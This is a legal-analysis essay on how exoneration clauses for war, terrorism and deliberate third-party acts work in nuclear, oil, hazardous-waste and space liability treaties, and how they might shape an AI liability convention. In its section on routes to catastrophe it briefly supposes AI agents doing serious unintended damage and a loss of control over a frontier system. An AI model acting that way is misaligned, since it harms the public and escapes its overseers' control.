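# Exoneration Clauses for War, Terrorism and Deliberate Misuse in AI Liability Conventions

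## How liability conventions work, and why AI has none yet

A civil liability convention is a treaty in which states settle in advance who must compensate the victims of a dangerous activity, up to what amount, and in whose courts. States have concluded such treaties for nuclear power, oil shipped by sea and other hazardous activities. The operator, such as the company that runs the reactor or owns the ship, must pay for the harm even if it did nothing wrong. In exchange, victims must bring their claims by a deadline, the operator's total liability is often capped, and an exoneration clause frees it from paying for harm with any of a few listed causes. Nearly all of these clauses list war, and some also list harm that an outsider caused on purpose.

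Since 2024, several researchers and advocacy groups have proposed similar rules for the developers of the most capable AI systems. Exoneration clauses would probably matter more for AI than for reactors. Reactor disasters are typically accidents, but many of the AI disasters people worry about involve an attacker who uses a model to design a pathogen or bring down a power grid. A treaty that excused the developer whenever there was an attacker might excuse it in most of the cases that led states to negotiate. How often it would do so depends on the clause's wording, which is hard to understand without the liability rules around it.

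### The parts of a convention

The 1960 Paris Convention, a nuclear treaty, has all the usual parts of a liability convention. The preamble to the consolidated text, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022), lists sixteen governments, nearly all European, and states their two competing aims of compensating victims adequately and not hindering peaceful nuclear power. The parties explained their choices in an official commentary, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020).

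Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm even if no one proves fault. The parties chose it because many legal systems already presumed that whoever engages in a dangerous activity is liable for its hazards, and because an outsider could hardly prove negligence inside something as complex as a reactor.

Channelling directs every claim to the operator alone. If a supplier delivered a defective valve, the victim cannot sue the supplier, and as a rule the operator cannot recover its money from the supplier either. The case for this is mostly about insurance. If victims could sue suppliers, each supplier would have to insure the same risk, and insurers' capacity is limited. Victims also avoid years of suits and counter-suits over whose fault it was. The drawback is that a careless supplier escapes liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) recounts that Germany and Austria contested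 the arrangement during the drafting. Even if someone steals nuclear fuel and it then causes an incident, liability stays with the operator who last held it or who had taken on liability for it.

A cap is the most that an operator can owe for one incident. The current Paris Convention sets a floor instead, though nuclear treaties are known for caps. It requires each state to make its operators liable for at least €700 million per incident, with lower floors of €70 million for low-risk installations and €80 million for transport. A state may cap liability at the figure it chooses or, as some do, set no cap. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability at the insurance the industry can obtain, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). Caps partly favour industry, but Trout defends them in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He argues that because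 bankruptcy already caps every company's liability, the law does better to set a cap well above what a company could pay by itself and require it to buy insurance. He applies this argument to AI developers.

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that there is money to compensate victims. A nuclear operator under the Paris Convention must hold insurance or other financial security for the full required amount, and an insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling. If the money is unavailable, for example because the insurer has gone bankrupt, the state where the installation stands must provide it, up to a limit of at least €700 million.

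Time limits restrict the operator's liability. Victims have thirty years from the incident to sue for death or injury and ten years for everything else. National law may also require them to sue within a set period, of at least three years, after they learn of the damage and the operator's identity. The thirty-year limit is a compromise, because radiation can take decades to make someone ill but insurers do not want to hold reserves forever.

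The treaty allows very few exonerations. An operator cannot plead an act of God or the intervention of a third party, even one whom nobody could have foreseen or stopped. The parties reasoned that if any precaution is possible, only the people running the plant can take it, not those living nearby. The operator's only defence is for armed conflict and similar upheavals, though courts may, where national law allows, reduce the compensation of a victim who brought the harm on himself intentionally or by gross negligence.

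### Who sues whom

Suppose a pump fails in a French reactor and the release contaminates a farm in Belgium. The farmer sues the company the French authorities have designated as the operator, so she does not have to work out who was really in charge. She sues in France, because only the courts of the country where the incident happened have jurisdiction, and France must assign all claims from the incident to a single court. With her consent, the Belgian state may bring the case for her.

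The claimant has to prove that she suffered a loss that the treaty covers and that the nuclear incident caused it. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or explain why the incident happened. If she wins, the operator or its insurer pays, and the judgment is enforceable in the other member states without rehearing the merits.

Under strict liability, the farmer must still prove causation. If there had been no release and buyers had refused her milk because of a rumour, she would get nothing, since there is no nuclear damage without radiation. If she developed cancer twenty years after a release, she would have to show that the release caused it, a link the parties concede is hard to establish or refute. An AI convention would have the same gap. The victim of a cyberattack would not need to show that a developer trained its model carelessly, but she would need to show that the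 harm came from that model and not from another one, or from a human attacker who did not need it.

### An exoneration is not a scope exclusion, a cap or a recourse right

If an invading army shells the reactor instead, Article 9 of the Paris Convention frees the operator from liability. The farmer cannot sue the operator for negligence under ordinary Belgian or French law either, even if it kept running the reactor near a front line. Article 6 bars operator liability for nuclear damage outside the convention, and that bar applies even when the convention gives her nothing. Ordinary law still lets her sue an individual who meant to cause the damage, in this case presumably an enemy soldier.

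A scope exclusion, unlike an exoneration, takes the harm outside the treaty altogether. The Paris Convention excludes radioisotopes that have reached their final form for use in medicine or industry and have left the nuclear installation, because insurers handle that risk in the normal course of business. A patient injured by such a source may have to prove fault, but she can sue the hospital, the manufacturer or both, and no treaty cap or deadline applies. She can therefore be better off than a victim who is covered by the convention but faces an exonerated operator.

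The labels are not perfectly reliable. The Paris Convention also leaves out damage to the nuclear site itself, yet it still bars ordinary lawsuits against the operator for that damage, except for contractual claims. It is therefore worth checking whether a draft treaty keeps that bar. An AI treaty that left military systems out of its scope would send victims to national law, which may or may not help them. One that covered those systems, exonerated the developer for armed conflict and kept nuclear-style channelling would leave victims with no claim against the developer anywhere.

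Unlike an exoneration, a cap reduces the amount owed but leaves the claim intact. Recourse is the operator's right to recover from a wrongdoer what it has paid to victims. The Paris Convention allows recourse only where a contract expressly provides for it, or where an individual intended the damage, in which case the operator can recover from that individual but not from their employer.

If a terrorist blows up a reactor, the Paris Convention requires the operator to compensate a farmer who suffers damage. The operator then has a claim against the terrorist, which is probably worthless. Under a treaty that exonerates operators for harm that third parties cause on purpose, the farmer holds that claim instead. The exoneration clause therefore determines whether the operator or the farmer bears the loss when the terrorist cannot pay.

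### Where AI stands

As of October 2026, there is no liability convention for AI. The Global Public Policy Institute's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the first binding international treaty on AI. That convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not make any developer strictly liable to victims or require anyone to carry insurance.

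Scholars have published mostly outlines on the subject. Tran's paper comes closest to a liability convention. It compares vaccine-injury schemes, International Monetary Fund crisis lending, environmental regimes and the nuclear treaties, and concludes that an AI regime would probably need some mix of strict liability, pooled compensation funds, channelling and international risk-sharing. Tran calls the work "conceptual and diagnostic" and declines to propose an institutional design.

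Tran discusses exonerations in one passage, writing that the nuclear conventions do not excuse operators for deliberate attacks or terrorism, and that the Paris Convention also rejects exemptions for natural disasters, armed conflict, hostilities and civil war. For the Paris Convention, the claims about terrorism and natural disasters are correct, because the commentary expressly keeps the operator liable for terrorist acts and Article 9 does not list natural disasters. The claim about war is wrong, because Article 9 excuses operators for armed conflict, hostilities, civil war and insurrection. The error is small, but a drafter who relied on it would believe that copying the nuclear model gives victims of a wartime AI attack a claim against the developer.

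Other proposals concern the form or reach of an AI treaty. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, argue for a framework convention, in which states first agree on general commitments and later add detailed protocols. They want a hybrid, with wide scope but specific obligations from the start where states already agree, and they criticize most plans for new AI institutions for skipping questions of treaty design. Under their model, a liability regime could be added as a later protocol. ICT4Peace (2026) would limit the binding part of a treaty to loss of control over frontier systems and to misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, and would apply it only above a threshold of computing power and capability. It cites as precedent the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when states agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

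Legal drafting has gone further at the national and regional level. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The group argues that their work is abnormally dangerous, like blasting, and that victims cannot prove negligence when the company holds the evidence. Trout's 2024 scheme of strict, exclusive and capped liability, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates, borrows from nuclear law but is not a treaty. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased the victim's burden of proof, but the EU never adopted it.

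AI has no liability convention, partly for technical reasons. A nuclear regulator can name the operator, but with AI there are more candidates. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American company's is not. An AI incident is also harder to define than a release of radiation. Commercial interests are another obstacle. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers use their contracts to push liability down to smaller firms, and channelling would undo that. Sums like €700 million could also shut out countries with little capital and thin insurance markets.

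The political obstacle is rivalry, above all between the United States and China. Rivalry explains why there is no global treaty better than it explains why there is no treaty at all. The nuclear conventions date from the Cold War, and the Paris regime ran separately from its wider United Nations counterpart, the Vienna Convention of 1963, until the late 1980s. A group of like-minded states could start an AI convention in the same way, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China, so a convention without both countries would miss many of them. Such treaties are also slow to change. The Paris parties signed their latest amendments in February 2004, and these took effect in January 2022.

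AI has no liability convention yet, so any account of how one would treat a given catastrophe is legal analysis by analogy with treaties on other subjects. No court has applied a liability convention's exoneration clause to an AI developer.

### Four routes to catastrophic harm

An exoneration clause sorts harm by who caused it and with what intent, with little regard to the weapon. The same engineered virus could come under a war defence, a terrorism defence or neither, depending on who released it. The following division is therefore more useful here than one into biological, cyber and military risks.

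1. Private misuse: a person or group acting for no state uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, for example to get help with making a biological weapon.
2. State attack: a government, or a group under its direction, uses AI to attack another country, with a system that the developer did not supply for military purposes. The attacker may have built the model, subscribed to it under a false name, or stolen its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who holds a copy to run it.
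3. Military use: armed forces use a system that a developer did supply to them, and catastrophe follows, either because they intended the damage or because the system misjudged something. An AI tool in a nuclear command chain that mistakes an exercise for an attack would belong here.
4. Unintended agent harm: AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, do serious damage that no person intended. Loss of control over a frontier system is the extreme case.

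A real event may involve more than one of these routes. A criminal could set an agent to rob one bank, and the agent could take down a country's payment network in the process. The distinctions still matter, because under most conventions the operator's duty to pay depends on distinctions like these. If states copied an existing treaty's exoneration clauses into an AI convention, on which of these four routes could victims still recover compensation from the developer?

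## The armed-conflict clause

The nuclear conventions excuse the operator from liability for war damage, and the main convention on oil spills excuses the shipowner. A newer treaty on genetically modified organisms lets states do the same in their own law. The clause is rarely longer than a sentence, but the versions differ on how close the link between the fighting and the damage must be and on who must prove that link. Most of the hard cases depend on those two points.

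### The wording

Article 9 of the Paris Convention, in the consolidated text of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, exempts the operator from liability for an incident "directly due to an act of armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, or insurrection". Article IV(3)(a) of the 1963 Vienna Convention uses almost the same wording. A 1997 protocol amended it so that the operator is exempt only "if he proves that the nuclear damage is directly due to" one of the same four events.

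The 1969 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage and its 1992 revision both make a tanker's owner strictly liable for spills. Under Article III(2)(a), the owner avoids liability by proving that the damage "resulted from" an act of war, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, or from an exceptional natural phenomenon.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010 covers damage to biodiversity from living modified organisms, such as engineered crops. Article 6 lets each state decide whether its own law will include exemptions for an "act of war or civil unrest", for acts of God, and for anything else it sees fit.

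| Treaty | Events that excuse | Link required | Who must prove it | Natural disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention as amended in 2004, Article 9 | Armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, insurrection | Incident "directly due to" the act | Not stated | No defence |
| Vienna Convention, 1963, Article IV(3) | Armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, insurrection | Incident "directly due to" the act | Not stated | Defence, unless national law removes it |
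| Vienna Convention as amended in 1997, Article IV(3) | Armed conflict, hostilities, civil war, insurrection | Damage "directly due to" the act | Operator | No defence |
| Oil convention, 1969 and 1992, Article III(2)(a) | War, hostilities, civil war, insurrection | Damage "resulted from" the act | Shipowner | Defence |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, Article 6 | War, civil unrest | Left to national law | Left to national law | States may add a defence |

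"Civil unrest" is broader than any equivalent term in the nuclear or oil treaties. It plainly covers a riot, for example, which would be hard to call an insurrection. The Supplementary Protocol also sets no causal test, so two member states could apply very different defences to damage from the same escaped organism.

### What counts as armed conflict

None of these clauses mentions a declaration of war. Whether an "armed conflict" exists depends on the facts, whatever governments call it. If the oil convention had said only "act of war," a shipowner's opponents might have argued that the exemption requires a formal war, but the convention also lists "hostilities," which largely defeats that argument.

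The treaties do not define their terms. *Nuclear Liability in Respect of Ukraine's Nuclear Installations under Russian Military Control*, published in a Nuclear Energy Agency law bulletin (2024), takes a definition from the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law. The article is by Nathalie Horbach and Omer Brown, two members of the expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear liability. The Commission defines armed conflict as resort to armed force between states, or protracted fighting between a government and an organised armed group. It wrote the definition to settle how wars affect treaties in general, and a court hearing a compensation claim need not adopt it. If a court did, a single missile strike by one state on another would probably count as armed conflict, while fighting between a government and an armed group would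 have to last for some time.

An early draft of the Vienna Convention had "invasion" where the final text has "hostilities". The negotiators, who had nuclear-powered ships in mind, preferred the new word because "invasion" suggests troops, ships or aircraft on foreign territory, and one state can attack another without sending anyone there. The same reasoning would apply to an attack over a computer network, if it amounts to hostilities at all.

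The conflict need not be between states, since the clause also lists civil war and insurrection. Marianna Novotná and Jakub Handrlica, law professors in Trnava and Prague, draw on the IAEA's official explanatory text, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, to argue that these two terms now add little, because modern humanitarian law already treats fighting inside one country as armed conflict. "Insurrection" may still matter for an uprising that never becomes protracted. The British delegation to the Vienna negotiations described all the listed events as situations in which "law and order might break down".

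The clause does not cover terrorism, whatever the scale of the attack. The line between terrorism and armed conflict therefore matters to an operator but is hard to draw, because a group that bombs a reactor may look like terrorists to one court and insurgents to another. A court would presumably have to look at who the attackers were and whether they were already fighting the government.

### How close the link must be

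To escape liability, an operator must identify an act of war, not just show that a war was going on at the time. Under the nuclear treaties, that act must have directly caused the incident. Suppose a war cuts off a plant's supply of spare parts, the operator keeps the reactor running, and a worn pump fails a year later. The failure arguably "resulted from" the war, but it would be much harder to call it directly due to an act of war, because the operator's decision to keep the reactor running came in between.

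The oil convention also has a looser test of causation for war. Its defence for harm that a third party causes on purpose applies only if the third party "wholly caused" the damage, while its war defence has neither "wholly" nor "directly". This suggests that a shipowner could rely on the war defence even if its own crew contributed to the loss. But if a captain steered a tanker into a known minefield, a court might well decide that his recklessness was the real cause.

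The 1997 Vienna text also requires the damage itself to be directly due to the act of war. In the Paris text and the 1963 Vienna text, the incident must be directly due to the act, and the damage need only follow from the incident. If shells breached a reactor and officials then waited a week to evacuate a nearby town, an operator under the Paris Convention would need to show only that the shelling directly caused the breach. Under the 1997 text, the townspeople could argue that the delay was the direct cause of their illness. Lawyers for the victims would notice this difference, though the negotiators may not have intended it.

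The oil convention and the 1997 Vienna text explicitly put the burden of proof on the defendant, while the Paris text and the 1963 Vienna text do not mention it. Horbach and Brown expect this to make little practical difference, because the operator bears the burden anyway where liability is absolute.

Insurers exclude more war-related losses than the treaties do. According to Horbach and Brown, nuclear insurers have introduced a clause that removes cover for loss "directly or indirectly" due to war, and Ukrainian plants that are still insured now have it in their policies. If a war leads to an accident only indirectly, the operator remains liable under the convention but has no insurance to cover the loss, and the state must make up the shortfall within the liability limit, as under the Paris Convention.

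### Why the drafters excused war

In their commentary, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency publishes, the parties to the Paris Convention justified this clause mainly by saying that armed conflict and civil war are the responsibility of the state as a whole. The thought is that a power company does not start wars and should not have to pay for them. The Vienna negotiators worked from an older version of the commentary, which said "the nation as a whole".

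The Vienna negotiators had more doubts. According to Horbach and Brown, they did not at first agree that war should excuse the operator at all, since absolute liability was meant to make whoever runs an exceptionally dangerous activity pay for the damage. Some members of the drafting committee then suggested taking the wording of a 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships, although the full committee had not decided that war should be an automatic defence. The ships convention never entered into force, but the Vienna Convention contains its clause almost word for word.

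Operators' lack of control was another reason. The argument for denying them other defences is that only they can take precautions, but this does not apply to war, because no company can fortify a power station against an army. A United States court took the same view in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* in 1968, after opponents of two new reactors in southern Florida pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the danger of enemy attack. The court held that Congress had not expected an applicant to show that its plant could withstand any attack by a foreign enemy.

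The negotiators also worried about insurance. One delegate, arguing for an exemption for natural disasters, warned that cover against these or war would be exorbitant, if available at all, and that an undefined burden could cripple nuclear power in countries such as Japan. He reasoned that if war was a fair defence, an earthquake must be too, because people can prevent wars but not earthquakes. The 1960 Paris and 1963 Vienna texts accordingly excused grave natural disasters as well, unless national law provided otherwise.

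The 1997 Vienna Protocol and the 2004 Paris Protocol later removed the natural-disaster defence but kept the armed-conflict clause. The cost of insurance cannot fully explain the difference, since the delegate's point applied to both. Control explains it better, because engineers can design a plant to withstand earthquakes and floods, at least up to a point, and regulators require them to. The natural-disaster defence may also have been almost useless to operators already. Japan kept one in its own statute, but nobody invoked it after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant. When the Japanese parliament passed the law, its members had in mind something like a meteorite strike.

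After an earthquake there is nobody else to sue, but after a war, one representative said in the Vienna negotiations, the combatants would be liable under ordinary law. Holding them liable required a special provision, because the convention channels all liability to the operator, and insurrectionists who blew up a reactor could otherwise have escaped liability. To close this gap, Sweden and Denmark proposed the exception for individuals who mean to cause damage.

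These reasons are better arguments for making the state pay than for leaving the victims with nothing. If war is the nation's responsibility, the nation should compensate the war's victims, but the clause removes the operator's duty without putting one on the state. The case for leaving victims uncompensated is weaker still when they live across the border, in a country that may have had no part in the war. The Vienna drafters' comments on the draft allowed a state to narrow the exonerations in its own law. Horbach and Brown conclude that a state could make its operators liable even for war if it guaranteed the compensation itself, but Ukraine has not done so.

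### The space treaty has no such clause

The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects makes the state that launches an object absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. It has no armed-conflict clause. Under Article VI, the launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side. It loses this defence if its own activities that caused the damage broke international law.

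So if an enemy attack sent a satellite out of control and it fell on a neutral country, the launching state would still owe compensation and could not use the war as a defence. The convention does not specify whether two states at war with each other would keep paying under it. That is a question of general treaty law.

The omission makes sense given the reasons for the nuclear clause. A company can argue that war is the nation's responsibility, but that argument is no defense under the space treaty, which makes the nation itself pay. Insurance also matters less, because a government can pay from taxes. States have settled only one claim under the treaty, and it did not involve war. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars after its satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978.

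The space treaty shows that states can accept absolute liability for a dangerous technology without an exception for war, at least when the states themselves are liable. The lesson for other treaties is limited, because most operators are companies.

### Zaporizhzhia

The nuclear clause was mostly theoretical until Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian forces took the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, after heavy fighting in March 2022. They still held it in February 2026, when the Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group (2026) called this the first military occupation of an operational nuclear power plant. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that holds the licence, lost control of the plant. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, took over its operation after Russia declared the region annexed in September 2022. Shells and drones have repeatedly hit the site. No radioactive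 release had occurred when Horbach and Brown wrote.

The 1963 Vienna text applies to the Zaporizhzhia plant because Russia and Ukraine are both parties to it, and Ukraine signed the 1997 protocol but never ratified it. Ukrainian courts would hear the claims, including those of victims in neighbouring countries that belong to the same treaty system. *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (Novotná and Handrlica, 2024) gives the clearest published answer to how the courts should rule. It concludes that an artillery strike that directly causes an incident excuses the operator, but that interference by Russian forces with the safe monitoring of the plant does not.

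#### A release after shelling

Commentators agree that the clause applies when a shell breaks open a store of spent fuel. It probably also applies when a shell causes a release by hitting something else. In October 2022, shelling cut the plant's last external power line, leaving it dependent on emergency diesel generators for cooling. Horbach and Brown think that if Russian forces had done this and a release had followed, the operator could likely have invoked the war defence. "Directly" therefore does not seem to require a direct hit, only that nothing but ordinary machine failure comes between the attack and the release.

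The destruction of the Kakhovka Dam in June 2023 is a harder example. The plant stands on the shore of the reservoir behind that dam. Reports at the time found no immediate risk, but if a loss of cooling water had caused an accident months later, the operator would have had time to find another supply. A claimant would argue that the operator's failure to do so was the direct cause.

The clause covers any act of armed conflict, lawful or not, so it should not matter which army fired. Horbach and Brown nevertheless give great weight to who the attacker was. In March 2022 Ukraine accused the Russian army of attacking an experimental reactor in Kharkiv, while Russia claimed that Ukrainian sabotage groups had mined the area to blame Moscow. Horbach and Brown think a release from a Russian army attack would likely have excused the operator, and one from the alleged Ukrainian sabotage would not.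 The second conclusion is open to doubt. A mine that one side's forces lay during a war to gain an advantage over the other looks much like an act of hostilities. It would look like sabotage in the treaty's sense only if the people who laid it were acting on their own.

#### A release after neglect under occupation

Suppose instead that Russian soldiers keep engineers away from a cooling system, and it fails for lack of maintenance. Energoatom has no control at all, which is the situation the drafters had in mind when they excused operators. But the wording of the clause may not cover the failure, because no one has fired at anything and it is not obvious that neglect is an "act of armed conflict".

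Novotná and Handrlica hold that the defence fails, relying mainly on Horbach and Brown, but the support is weaker than they suggest. Horbach and Brown write that the defence would not cover an occupation in which the plant's safe operation "is not otherwise jeopardised". Soldiers who interfere with safety monitoring do jeopardise safe operation. Horbach and Brown treat that case as a question of fact and look partly to the occupiers' purpose. A release would probably not count as a direct result of the war if the soldiers were there to keep the plant safe from others, but it might if they held the plant in order to let an incident happen.

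Purpose is a hard test to apply because a court in Kyiv would have to establish what Russian commanders intended. A test based on what the soldiers did would be easier. If an officer forbids a specific repair and the part then fails, the order looks like an act of armed conflict and the causal link to the release is short. The defence should fail on the wording alone if the plant deteriorates over years of bad management, because there is no single identifiable act.

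In that second case Energoatom would pay for the occupier's neglect, which seems unfair. Novotná and Handrlica argue that whoever actually controls the plant should be liable instead. The Vienna Convention defines the operator as the person whom the state has "designated or recognised", and in their view the drafters added "recognised" to cover people who run a plant without a licence. Rosatom would then be the operator at Zaporizhzhia and exclusively liable, under Ukrainian law and in Ukrainian courts. They add that treating Rosatom as the operator would not legitimise the occupation.

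The text does not support this result, attractive as it is. The state where the plant stands designates or recognises the operator. That state is Ukraine, and its licence holder is Energoatom. Horbach and Brown start from the position that Ukraine and its operators remain liable in principle, although they accept that the occupation puts the meaning of "operator" in question. Even a successful claimant would have to enforce a Ukrainian judgment against a Russian state company.

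If Rosatom is the operator, the clause oddly excuses it when artillery hits the plant, even if the artillery is Russian. The Vienna Convention has no equivalent of the space treaty's rule against pleading a defence when the damage comes from one's own breach of international law.

#### A release after an ordinary fault

If a valve fails during a lull in the fighting because of a manufacturing defect, no act of armed conflict caused the resulting release, and the operator is liable as it would be in peacetime. The drafters' reasons support the same answer, since the convention places risks like a defective valve on operators. On the usual reading the operator is Energoatom, backed by the Ukrainian state, and on Novotná and Handrlica's reading it is Rosatom.

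In practice, such a fault would be hard to tell from war damage. According to a post on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, which concerns the law on attacks rather than liability, the danger at a plant in a war zone builds up from many sources: lost outside power, strained emergency systems, staff who work under coercion, interrupted maintenance and fighting nearby. The same valve might have held if a rested crew had inspected it on schedule. Each of these pressures comes from the war, but "directly due" fits none of them easily. A clause that requires one act and one direct effect is likely to leave the operator liable for this kind of slow damage.

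The burden of proof makes that outcome even more likely. To use the defence, Energoatom would have to show what caused the release at a plant it does not control. The logs, the damaged equipment and most of the witnesses would be under Russian control, and Ukraine's nuclear regulator has said since March 2022 that it cannot oversee the site. Energoatom could therefore lose even if a Russian shell had caused the release.

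## Clauses on intentional acts by third parties and on terrorism

Few deliberate attacks are acts of war. The armed-conflict clause does not help an operator when a dismissed worker wrecks a pump or terrorists bomb a chemical plant in a country at peace. Whether the operator must pay then depends on a second clause, which covers harm that a third party causes on purpose. The oil convention and the 1999 Basel Protocol on cross-border shipments of hazardous waste have a strict version of this clause. The Lugano Convention, a 1993 Council of Europe treaty on activities dangerous to the environment, has a version that rewards good security. The nuclear conventions have no such clause.

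### How the clauses differ

Article III(2)(b) of the *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage* (1969), as published by Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, exempts a tanker's owner from liability if the owner proves that a third party "wholly caused" the damage through something it did, or failed to do, "with intent to cause damage". The 1992 revision kept this defence. The owner must prove every element, and each is open to dispute.

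The convention does not define "third party". A pirate is clearly one, but an engineer on the tanker who opens a valve out of spite probably is not, because Article III(4) of the 1969 text forbids victims to sue the owner's "servants or agents" at all. If the engineer counted as a third party, the owner would be excused too, and the victims would have nobody to sue. Courts should avoid that result if they can. The 1992 revision closed this gap by allowing suits against crew members who cause the damage on purpose.

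The defence requires the attacker to have intended damage, but apparently not pollution, because it uses the plain word "damage" instead of the convention's defined term, "pollution damage". On that reading, it covers a bomber who wants to kill the crew and never thinks about the cargo. The owner would have more difficulty relying on it if thieves spilled oil while siphoning it off, because they meant to steal the oil, not to spill it.

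The Basel Protocol would treat those thieves differently. Article 4(5) excuses the liable party, usually the exporter at first and later the disposer, if the damage is wholly the result of a third party's wrongful intentional conduct. This wording requires intent only for the conduct, not for the damage, so the exemption would apply if a gang hijacked a lorry for its engine and dumped the toxic load in a ditch. The exemption is therefore broader than the oil convention's on intent but equally strict on causation, since both use the word "wholly".

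Article 8(b) of the Lugano Convention does not use the word "wholly". To avoid liability, the operator must prove that a third party caused the damage intentionally, despite safety measures appropriate to the type of dangerous activity. Under this precaution condition, a court examines the quality of the operator's security, whereas under the sole-cause condition created by "wholly", it looks for anything else that contributed to the harm.

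The drafters of the nuclear liability conventions rejected all third-party defences. According to the IAEA explanatory text, the Vienna Convention calls liability "absolute" to make that clear. Some commentators prefer "strict" because the convention exempts operators from liability for damage caused by war, but the choice of term has no practical consequences.

### Sabotage through an open gate

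Suppose that a guard at a dangerous site leaves a gate open, and a man with a private grudge against the company walks in and opens a valve. The release reaches a river and kills the fish at a farm downstream. If the farmer sues, each treaty requires him to prove his loss and its link to the release, but he does not have to mention the open gate. The treaties differ in how the operator can respond.

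#### The oil convention

Suppose the site is a private jetty where a tanker is unloading, and the guard works for the tanker's owner. The owner can probably prove who opened the valve and that this person meant harm. The owner must also prove that this person's act was the sole cause of the damage, which the farmer would dispute by pointing to the gate.

The owner can reply that the man would have climbed the fence anyway, so the open gate made no difference. This could work, but the owner must prove what the man would have done if the gate had been closed. The owner can also argue that a deliberate act breaks the chain of causation, making any earlier carelessness legally irrelevant. Many legal systems accept some form of that argument in ordinary negligence cases, but it should fail here. Every case under this defence involves a deliberate act, so if a deliberate act always displaced earlier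 carelessness, the word "wholly" would be redundant.

The defence therefore fails entirely, and the owner cannot ask the court to divide the loss and assign most of it to the saboteur. The owner does keep the cap on its liability. Under the 1969 text, an owner loses the cap only if the incident resulted from its "actual fault or privity", which means roughly that the company itself was to blame. A guard's lapse is not enough for that, but the company might be to blame if its managers had known for months that the lock was broken.

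The outcome is less certain if the guard works for the port, because the owner has then done nothing wrong. On a literal reading, the defence still fails, because the port's carelessness contributed to the damage, which was therefore not "wholly" caused by a person who intended it. An owner would reply that "wholly" is meant to exclude the defence only when the owner's own side contributed to the damage.

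A Swedish case helps somewhat to interpret "wholly", which also appears in a neighbouring defence that covers a government's negligent upkeep of lights and other navigational aids. In 1977 the Soviet tanker *Tsesis* struck a rock missing from the official chart. Sweden's Supreme Court excused the owner in 1983 because it traced the spill to the authorities' failure to correct the chart. The ship's course was also a physical cause of the spill, so "wholly" cannot mean that nothing else contributed. It seems to mean that nobody else was at fault in a way that mattered. This helps an owner whose ship was simply in the wrong place, but it does not settle the case of the port's guard, who was at fault.

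The defence also has an odd effect on insurance. Victims may sue the owner's insurer directly, and the insurer can raise the owner's defences as well as the defence that the damage resulted from the owner's own wilful misconduct. Suppose someone deliberately holes a tanker and nobody's carelessness contributes. If a stranger did it, neither the owner nor the insurer is liable. If the owner did it, say for the insurance money, the owner is liable without a cap but the insurer is still not liable, so victims depend on whatever assets the owner has left after losing the ship.

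#### The Lugano Convention

To avoid liability for sabotage at a chemical plant under the Lugano Convention, the company has to prove that the saboteur succeeded despite appropriate safety measures. The convention leaves open how a single lapse in those measures affects this defence.

The company would argue that its fence, patrols, alarms and training were appropriate measures if they matched those of well-run plants of the same type, and that one guard's lapse does not change that. The farmer would answer that a gate is a safety measure only when it is closed. The word "despite" supports the farmer, since it suggests that the attacker overcame the measures, and someone who enters through an open gate has not overcome it. The purpose of strict liability also favours the farmer, because a company that could escape liability by pointing to good procedures on paper would be liable for little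 more than negligent management. On balance the defence should fail, although a court could reasonably decide otherwise.

EU law has a similar test. Under the Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, an operator need not bear the cost of cleaning up environmental damage if a third party caused it even though appropriate safety measures were "in place". The third party need not have acted intentionally. The phrase "in place" is slightly more favourable to the operator than the Lugano Convention's wording, because a safety system can be in place and still fail.

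#### The nuclear conventions

If the site is a nuclear reactor, the operator must compensate the farmer unless it can show that the saboteur was carrying out an act of armed conflict. The farmer's claim does not otherwise depend on the gate, the fence, the rota or the saboteur's state of mind. If the release also injured the saboteur, his is the only claim that might be reduced or refused. The operator may try to recover the money from him, and its regulator may investigate the security at the gate, but the farmer does not have to wait for either.

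#### When the two conditions give opposite answers

Neither condition is stricter in every case. Suppose instead that the chemical plant has no fence, in breach of every industry standard, and the saboteur attacks with a drone from a mile away. The company is exonerated under the sole-cause condition because the missing fence did not contribute to the damage. Under the precaution condition it would struggle to escape liability, because it cannot prove that the saboteur succeeded despite appropriate measures when it had not taken them. A court might read in a requirement that the missing measure would have helped, but the text does not contain one.

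Suppose the plant has excellent security, but one sensor was down for an hour of repairs when the saboteur happened to pass it. That gap contributed to the damage, so the sole-cause condition defeats the defence. The precaution condition probably does not, since plants of that type sometimes have sensors down for repair.

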